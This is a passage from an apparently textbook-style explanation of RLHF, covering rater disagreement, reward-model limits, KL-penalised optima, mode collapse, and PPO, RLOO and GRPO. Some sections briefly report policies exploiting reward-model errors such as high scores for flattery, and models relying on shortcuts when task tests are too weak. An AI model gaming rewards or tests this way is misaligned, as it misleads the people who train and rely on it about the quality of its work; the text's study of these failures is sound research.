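| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four Reddit summaries | Labellers with labellers | 46% | 25% |
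| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four Reddit summaries | Researchers with researchers | 61% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two Reddit summaries | Labellers with labellers | 72% | 50% |
| InstructGPT | Better of two responses | Labellers with labellers | 73% | 50% |
| Anthropic | Better of two assistant responses | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 50% |

These agreement rates limit the measured accuracy of any reward model. If a share $q$ of raters favours the more popular response in every pair, two raters agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is 72% when $q$ is about 83%. Even a perfect reward model could therefore match a single rater's choice at most about 83% of the time. If $q$ varies from pair to pair, the limit is lower.

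The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement, but treats all of it as random error around a shared score. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two pairs of summaries from the Stiennon data. Annotators were unanimous on one pair and split 11 to 11 on the other. The model represents an even split by giving both summaries the same score, which is reasonable if all 22 annotators found them equally good, but hides the disagreement if half firmly wanted one kind of summary and half another.

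Some of the disagreement does seem to be error. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Even so, the project usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more pairs, and it is impossible to tell from a single label whether the rater was careless or had different tastes.

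*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* objects that reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward, but human preferences change over time. This affects comparisons less than ratings. When Ziegler and colleagues had labellers score outputs from 1 to 10, the scores drifted as the labellers got used to the policy's changing output. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by repeatedly asking for the same kind of comparison, and found the results roughly constant.

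### One population

Even if each rater is consistent, their combined choices can be impossible to represent with a single score. Suppose three people rank three summaries of an email, where A gives the date, B gives the place and C explains the purpose.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana and Cleo prefer summary A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each summary wins one comparison and loses another by two votes to one. No score can match these majorities, because it would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three summaries the same score, so it predicts that each summary in a pair is preferred half the time, when one is actually preferred two-thirds of the time.

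Munos and colleagues give an equivalent example, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts the built-in transitivity of score-based models as a decisive disadvantage. The example shows that cycles are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common among people who rate text.

Munos and colleagues also prove that whenever no score fits the choices exactly, the fitted reward scores depend on which responses people happened to compare. If summary C hardly ever appears in the data, A scores about 0.69 above B, but if A is rare instead, B scores about 0.69 above C.

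Siththaranjan and colleagues show how a fitted reward model ranks responses when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater applied. With unlimited data, every pair compared equally often and a flexible enough model, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average chance that each beats another response from the set.

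Borda count is an old voting rule whose winner can depend on which other options are included. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it scores highest. If C were not in the data, A would win. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

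A minority with a lot at stake can lose out too. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of students are well off and gain 1 unit of benefit from a response that omits the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units from a response that mentions it. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 2, against 0.8 for leaving it out. But 80% of the choices favour leaving it out, so that response scores higher by $\ln 4\approx 1.39$.

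Collecting more comparisons would not help. If the poorer students gained 3 units instead of 10, every student would still make the same choices, but the average benefit of mentioning the grant would be 0.6, and leaving it out would be the better policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

They also show that the standard fit gets this ranking right when the effect of the hidden context is independent from one response to the next and has the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions, but the Pell Grant case does not, because the disagreement there depends on what the response contains. Giving more weight to strong preferences is not always an improvement either, since the researchers warn that catering to the people with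 the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Repairs

One repair keeps the score but attaches a measure of disagreement. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, for instance a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_A$ or $\sigma_B$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

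where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that raters were applying different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the share of variation explained by the text itself was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. The method had detected the mixture without any label saying which criterion applied.

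They then ranked responses by the pessimistic end of the range, the score a response would exceed 99% of the time. With the version that performed best, the harmful response to a jailbreak ranked higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model, and accuracy on helpfulness was 2 percentage points lower. The improvement came from the pessimism, since the new models did worse than the ordinary one when responses were ranked by average score. The test used ready-made pairs of responses, so it did not measure how a policy trained on these scores would behave.

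Munos and colleagues instead give up the single score. Their preference model reads two responses together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. It can start as a language model that simply receives both responses and a question about which is better, and then train on human comparisons. Because it never has to place all responses on one line, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats:

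$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write a response and the policy whose response people prefer wins. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the equilibrium policy writes each summary a third of the time, because every other policy wins exactly half its comparisons against that mixture. In the 60/40 example, it always writes A. A random mixture seems fair when raters differ in taste, but it would be an odd way to settle a question of fact.

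On a summarisation task, one version of the method beat an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time, as judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large. The researchers say they were not trying to show that their approach is better, since the two methods used different learned models and they had not tuned the settings. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) offers a simpler way to play the game, in which the policy produces several attempts and each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats. This approach learned more efficiently than methods with a reward model, though it was tested on simulated control tasks rather than text.

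Neither game would help the students who need the Pell Grant. Answers that leave the grant out win 80% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy never mentions it. To do better, a developer would need information that the choices do not contain, such as how much the answer matters to each person or which kind of student is asking.

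## Maximising reward while staying close to the original model

The early RLHF projects looked for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The reason for the penalty is easiest to see by considering what happens when a developer maximises average reward alone, which is the obvious approach however the reward was obtained.

### The best policy for reward alone

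Suppose the model can write only three summaries of the email.

| Summary | Probability at the start | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There is a meeting | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2. There is a meeting on Tuesday | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3. There is a meeting on Tuesday in Room 4 | 0.1 | 2 |

The expected reward, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, starts at 0.5. Moving probability to summary 3 from either of the others raises it, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when summary 3 has all the probability. The same holds for any number of responses, because an average can equal the largest value only if all the weight is on that value. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any division of the probability among them gives the same expected reward, including putting it all on one response.

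Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use the term "distribution collapse" for what happens when a model trained only to maximise reward ends up giving one response per prompt. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible response, the best policy would still give every family that asked for a bedtime story the same one, because a reward that scores responses one at a time doesn't measure variety.

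Korbak and colleagues argue that a spread of outputs is useful even in translation or summarisation, where a single best output might seem to be enough. The spread shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that sample many outputs and look for agreement among them often do better than taking the single most likely output. These benefits would matter less if the reward were perfect, since one could then trust the top response.

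In studies of translation, dialogue, code generation and several other tasks, training on reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive. This is evidence that collapse happens in practice, but the loss of fluency also suggests that the reward was faulty, because a perfect reward would have given clumsy text a lower score.

### Charging for distance

With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

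$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

To find its maximum, we define a new distribution. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. If we put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, the terms with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and leave

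$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the policy is $\pi^*$.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, by setting the objective's derivative to zero while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. This derivation shows why the optimal policy usually spreads probability over several responses. At the optimum, $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ is the same for every response. Making a response more likely raises its penalty, so shifting probability towards it stops improving the objective once the extra penalty cancels the extra reward.

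For the three summaries, the optimum depends on $\beta$ as follows.

| $\beta$ | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

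When $\beta=1$, a policy that always wrote summary 3 would have a reward of 2 and a divergence of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, so its score after subtracting the divergence would be −0.30. The untrained model scores higher, at 0.5, and the optimal policy scores 0.77.

Only the ratio of the reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies $Z$ and every term in it by the same factor, which cancels. The arbitrary offsets that comparisons leave between prompts therefore do no harm here either.

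If the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry model and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Summary 3 scores 1 more than summary 2, so 73% of raters prefer it, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. The reference model's odds are 1 to 3, so the optimal policy's odds are 0.9 to 1.

Developers use much smaller coefficients. When Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of them for InstructGPT, people rated the results best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at both 0 and 2. At 0.02, the formula raises the raters' odds to the 50th power, so a 73% preference multiplies the reference odds by about $5\times10^{21}$. Training presumably stops well before reaching such a policy, and at these values the penalty may slow the policy's movement more than it determines where the policy would end up.

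### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues use the closed-form optimum to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about RLHF. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Maximising expected reward alone leads to distribution collapse.
2. Adding the KL penalty turns the problem into approximating a Bayesian posterior.
3. Other methods that approximate a target distribution, and do not maximise a reward, also work well.
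4. RLHF therefore succeeds because it approximates a distribution, and reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for it.

In the Bayesian interpretation, the reference model is the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. The evidence comes from the reward, through the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this factor and rescales the result, which gives $\pi^*$.

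An imaginary inspector could produce the optimal distribution without any training, by filtering the reference model's drafts. The inspector accepts each draft summary with probability $e^{(r-2)/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the inspector accepts 14% of the drafts of summary 1, 37% of those of summary 2 and all of those of summary 3. Overall, 29% of the drafts pass. Of these, 28% are summary 1, 38% are summary 2 and 34% are summary 3, which is exactly the optimum in the table.

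Korbak and colleagues treat this kind of filtering as another way to sample from the same posterior. It needs many drafts when good responses are rare. If the reference model wrote the best response once in a million attempts and $\beta$ were small, the filter would have to check about a million drafts to accept one.

Training instead uses variational inference. When a posterior is hard to sample from, statisticians choose a family of more convenient distributions and look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. The identity for $J(\pi)$ shows that RLHF does this, with the language model's parameters defining the family. It also shows that $J(\pi)/\beta$ is a lower bound on $\log Z$, called the evidence lower bound.

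This view has the benefit of separating the choice of a target from the search for a policy that matches it, so the target doesn't have to come from an exponentiated reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear but may otherwise behave as before. Its target sets the probability of every response with a swear word to zero and rescales the rest. If summary 1 contained a swear word, summaries 2 and 3 would have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, keeping their original 3 to 1 ratio.

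The evidence that other methods can work without maximising reward comes mainly from generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution by minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Korbak and colleagues report that its results are comparable with those of penalised reinforcement learning. They also cite supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whose loss measures divergence from the distribution of the training examples. They call this pattern a double dissociation, because reward maximisation fails without divergence minimisation, while divergence minimisation works alone.

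The identity is correct, but Korbak and colleagues also show that the penalised objective is an expected reward if one redefines the reward as $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. They regard this as a redescription that happens to fit and gives no reason for choosing such a reward. Their preference for the other explanation is reasonable, but it does not make the expected-reward description false.

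Using SFT to train a model towards $\pi^*$ would require example responses from $\pi^*$, which aren't available before training. Reinforcement learning needs only responses from the current policy and a way to score them.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given, although it is only a proxy for what people want and a policy can exploit its errors. They call their proposal preliminary and say it offers little help with practical choices such as the value of $\beta$. They also say it does not explain Anthropic's finding that the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

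### How concentrated the target is

Korbak and colleagues say that the Bayesian view explains why penalised training preserves the fluency and variety of the original model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula but argue that, with commonly used settings, the target distribution itself has little variety, so even a policy that matched it perfectly would have collapsed.

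They compare the probabilities of two responses under the optimum, which removes $Z$ from the calculation:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta=0.001$, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Noise in a reward model could easily produce a difference of 0.1 between the scores of two good answers.

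Equal rewards cause a different problem. The last term is then zero, so the ratio between the two responses' probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every value of $\beta$. If summaries 2 and 3 both earned a reward of 1, the policy would still write summary 2 three times as often. In Bayesian terms, evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their prior odds unchanged. This matters most for verifiable rewards, where all correct answers typically score 1. A correct but unusual solution therefore stays rare compared with the usual one, even if the penalty is lowered.

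When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, the optimum gives them equal probability at one value of $\beta$. For summaries 2 and 3 this value is $1/\ln 3\approx 0.91$, so summary 2 leads in the row for $\beta=1$ and summary 3 in the row for 0.5. In a simulation with two high-reward regions, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the preference should switch at about $\beta=0.132$, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

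*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimum does too. Summary 1 still has some probability at $\beta=0.1$, but it is about one in 80 million, so users would almost never see it. How much variety remains beyond a single response, which is what Korbak and colleagues had in mind, depends on the size of $\beta$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it, so someone has to tune the balance.

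GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. With equal rewards, the optimum never reverses the original model's preference, so it can explain a lasting preference for 1 but not the runs that settled on 2. Something in the training process must also have pushed those runs towards a single answer.

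Their remedy changes the rewards so that all the good responses have the same probability at the optimum. It picks one good response as an anchor and gives each other good response $z$ the anchor's reward plus $\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{anchor})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}$. The added term exactly offsets the reference model's bias. In many of the runs with these rewards, the model wrote 1 and 2 about equally often.

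The method also did well with a learned reward. On creative questions, its responses averaged 1.45 on a second reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 for a similar method without the change. The two methods scored almost the same on the reward model used in training (15.4 and 15.6).

### Forward and reverse KL

Researchers often blame the loss of variety on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{target})$, with the policy first, is called the reverse KL, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target}\,\|\,\pi)$ is called the forward KL.

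Reverse KL, like the KL penalty, increases by only a limited amount when the policy leaves out some of the target's good responses. Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability for one of them approaches zero.

The usual illustration is a target with two separate peaks and a policy that can only form a single bell curve. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and minimising the forward KL stretches it over both peaks and the empty space between them. People therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

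In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert uses this distinction to relate SFT to reinforcement learning. The SFT loss equals the forward KL from the distribution of the examples to the policy, plus a constant. The penalised objective equals, up to scale and a constant, the reverse KL from the policy to $\pi^*$. The policy is the first argument of the KL in RLHF because the average is over the policy's own responses.

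GX-Chen and colleagues object that the labels describe how a policy behaves when it is too simple to match its target. Both divergences are zero when the policy and the target are identical, so a flexible enough policy, perfectly trained, will match the target whichever divergence is used. Language models are far more flexible than a bell curve. If a language model policy lacks variety, the first thing to check is whether the target is itself varied.

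*Beyond Mode Collapse* disagrees, attributing the loss of variety to reverse KL, which it says reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds. Its method approximates forward KL instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also recommends looking beyond reverse KL. These explanations concern how training proceeds, while GX-Chen and colleagues mostly analyse the policy it is meant to reach, so both can be partly right. In the runs that settled on 2, for example, the course of training affected the result.

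Swapping the order in the penalty itself is a separate change, because it alters the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the penalty $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three summaries at $\beta=0.1$ this gives about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.94, so the weaker summaries survive at a visible rate where the ordinary penalty all but eliminates them. At $\beta=0.001$, however, summary 3 has more than 99.9% of the probability even with the forward penalty. Changing the direction slows the concentration without preventing it. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that following this objective is not the same as minimising a forward KL to any fixed target, so the "mass-covering" label does not simply carry over.

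### Setting β

For the 2019 experiments with GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. This made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach it:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

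Clipping keeps the error $e_t$ between −0.2 and 0.2, so $\beta$ can change by at most 2% per step. If the target is 8 nats and the divergence, estimated from sampled responses, is 12, the error would be 0.5, but the controller clips it to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the estimated divergence is 7 nats, $\beta$ falls by 1.25%. These changes compound, so 100 consecutive increases of 2% would make $\beta$ about seven times larger.

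The controller can lower the reward later in training. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with adaptive control started at $\beta=0.05$, and its reward began to fall midway through the run because the policy had moved so far from the original model that the penalty dominated the reward. Without KL control, both the reward and the divergence were higher.

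According to Lambert, most developers have since returned to a small fixed $\beta$ or removed the penalty. A fixed value is simpler, but the final distance from the original model then depends on the reward's scale, the length of training and chance.

### A reversed sign

While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to write text with positive sentiment, a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, they explain, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still kept the text natural. The policy was therefore trained to write the worst-rated text it could in natural English. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, the policy soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

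Since the text stayed fluent, the objective must have been $-\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. If both terms of $J$ had simply changed sign, the objective would have been $-\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which would have rewarded the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the text would have become incoherent. Presumably one flip reversed the whole reward, including the penalty, and the other reversed the penalty again, so only the ratings ended up with the wrong sign.

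The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$. For the three summaries at $\beta=0.5$, the policy would write summary 1, the worst one, 93% of the time. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that is likely under the reference model, and plenty of objectionable text is likely under a model trained on the web. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard that would let labellers halt the run when they saw what it was producing, much as any worker can stop a Toyota production line by pulling a cord.

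### Recipes without the penalty

By 2026 several prominent recipes had stopped using the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes removing it from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that the recipes for Kimi K2 through Kimi K3 have no penalty and no reference model. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trains small models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, also uses neither. Lambert, who worked on the project, says that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team set $\beta$ to zero.

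These recipes limit a different kind of drift. Developers normally use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute the updates. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers differently. The generating program may also be using an older version of the policy, up to four updates behind in TMax. The updates are then based on responses that the current policy might not have produced, and these differences add up over a long task. Lambert says that instability in TMax increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five.

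The remedy is to ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two programs. GLM-5's method drops a token from the update if the ratio of its two probabilities is below 1/2 or above 2. TMax instead drops a token if the difference between the probabilities exceeds 0.1. GLM-5's rule is stricter for unlikely tokens, and TMax's is stricter for likely ones. For example, if a token's probability is 0.001 in one program and 0.003 in the other, only GLM-5's rule drops it. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.65, only TMax's does.

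Neither rule limits how far the policy moves from its starting point over the whole run, since many small steps can add up to a large change. With $\beta=0$ the objective is again the expected reward, which is maximised when the distribution collapses. These recipes still produce useful models, probably because training ends long before the optimum, and this weakens Korbak and colleagues' premise as a claim about practice. TMax ran for 500 steps, and the team reported the checkpoint that did best on one of its benchmarks.

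Performance in TMax runs still often broke down after 300 steps. To stabilise training, besides dropping mismatched tokens, Ivison and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer and sampled more attempts at each task. They were surprised to find that a more reliable system for running the tasks could prevent a collapse at 300 steps and allow smooth training to 1,000.

These developers mostly used verifiable rewards, and some of their reasons apply more than others to learned rewards. The mismatch between the two programs does not depend on the source of the reward, so it would also affect a long conversation scored by a reward model. It would affect a single short reply much less.

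The argument from speed is weaker for learned rewards. When a reliable test provides the reward, the penalty mostly reduces the number of correct answers, but with a reward model, some of the lost reward would have come from the reward model's errors, such as high scores for flattery, and losing that does no harm. This doesn't establish that the penalty prevents such exploitation, but Lambert cites the lower risk of overoptimisation with verifiable rewards as one reason the penalty matters less now.

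Verifiable rewards can have errors too. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review their first set of 14,601 tasks, and it flagged 76% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairing the tests and removing tasks with other faults raised the trained model's score on a terminal benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%, probably because the model could no longer rely on shortcuts.

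*GUI-Libra* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which models learn to operate graphical interfaces. The reward depends on whether the model took the same action as a recorded demonstration, although other actions might have been just as good. Without the penalty, the policy's choices quickly became less varied. A small penalty kept them more varied and made scores on recorded tasks a better guide to success on live ones.

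For fully learned rewards, the InstructGPT result still favours a small penalty over none, but it dates from 2022 and concerns one model and one algorithm. The recent recipes offer only indirect evidence. *Kimi K3* (2026) includes general tasks in its reinforcement learning, so dropping the penalty is not confined to mathematics and code. GLM-5 describes removing the penalty in its reasoning stage. Its later stage for general tasks does use learned rewards, and the developers combine reward models with fixed rules and with language models that write out their evaluations. They warn that ordinary reward models are the easiest of the three to exploit. They also show responses written by human experts to the policy, to counter the verbose and formulaic style that training on model-written text tends to produce.

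The last stage of GLM-5's training pulls the policy back towards earlier versions of itself. Each stage had eroded some of the skills learned in previous ones, so the developers used on-policy distillation, with the final checkpoint of each earlier stage as a teacher. This minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the teacher, so it works much like the KL penalty towards the original model. The differences are that the teacher has already been through SFT or reinforcement learning, and that the policy is pulled back towards it after learning the new tasks.

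## How the update is computed from sampled responses

The formula for the optimal policy sums over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Instead, training moves the model toward the optimal policy in small steps, each computed from a batch of scored responses. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, is the best-known way to compute these steps. Most later algorithms try to do the same with fewer components.

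### From scores to a gradient

Neural networks learn by following gradients. The program computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, then moves all the parameters in the direction that improves it. This works for SFT because the text is fixed and its probability changes smoothly with the parameters.

In RLHF, a random draw comes between the parameters and the reward. Suppose the policy writes summary A, which earns a reward of 1, with probability 0.5. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes A if the number is below 0.5. If the number is 0.3, raising A's probability to 0.501 changes neither the summary nor the reward. The reward for a single sample stays constant under most small changes to the parameters and occasionally jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. This is true even when the reward model is a neural network, because its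 input is the finished tokens, not the probabilities they were sampled from.

The expected reward does change smoothly, because it depends on the probabilities. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

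The last form, called the score-function gradient, is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling. Lambert points out in *Lecture 3* that the code contains no explicit factor for a response's probability, because more likely responses appear more often in the batch. REINFORCE is the algorithm that uses this gradient directly. The vector $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move along it.

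For example, suppose a single parameter $\theta$ gives A a probability of $\sigma(\theta)$ and starts at $\theta=0$, where A and B are equally likely. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, a sample of A gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 and a sample of B gives 0. Their average is 0.25, which is the slope of the expected reward at $\theta=0$.

### Subtracting a baseline

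Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the reward model could just as well have given A 101 and B 100. The two estimates would then be 50.5 and −50. They would still average 0.25, but each would be off by about 50, so training would need an enormous number of samples to estimate the slope accurately.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, some guess at the reward to expect, from every reward. If $b$ does not depend on which response the policy happened to write, this leaves the average gradient unchanged:

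$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

With a baseline of 100.5, samples of A and B both give 0.25, so the noise is gone. Some noise always remains with real text, but a good baseline removes much of it.

The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage. If every response to a prompt scores about the same, the advantages are close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this for the full objective, including the KL penalty. The policy therefore learns slowly when the reward model gives its responses nearly equal scores, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

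### PPO

PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to estimate the expected final reward of an unfinished response (the value function). Leaving the KL penalty aside, a token's advantage could be either the change in the critic's prediction when the policy adds that token or the final reward minus the prediction before the token. PPO blends the two with a setting called $\lambda$, where 0 uses only the first and 1 uses only the second.

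In the three-token example, if the critic is accurate, $\lambda=0$ gives "Meeting" its true advantage of 0.1, while $\lambda=1$ gives 0.6 or −0.4, depending on the next word. The $\lambda=1$ estimate is noisier, but it averages 0.1 whatever the critic predicts after "Meeting". If the critic wrongly predicted 0.3 there instead of 0.5, $\lambda=0$ would give "Meeting" an advantage of −0.1 every time, and training would make a good word less likely.

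PPO also reuses each batch for several updates, because generating text is slow. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio of probabilities, and limits the effect of that ratio:

$$\min\!\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

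With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its probability passes 0.6. With a negative advantage, it stops once its probability falls below 0.4.

The old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the current batch, so it changes with every batch, while the reference model stays frozen. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ in a single step, and the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole of training.

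All this makes PPO expensive. It typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic.

### Comparing responses with one another

Sampling several responses to the same prompt makes the critic unnecessary, because the responses' rewards can serve as baselines for each other. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as each one's baseline. Because this baseline excludes the response's own reward, subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient.

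Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with the group's average and spread:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

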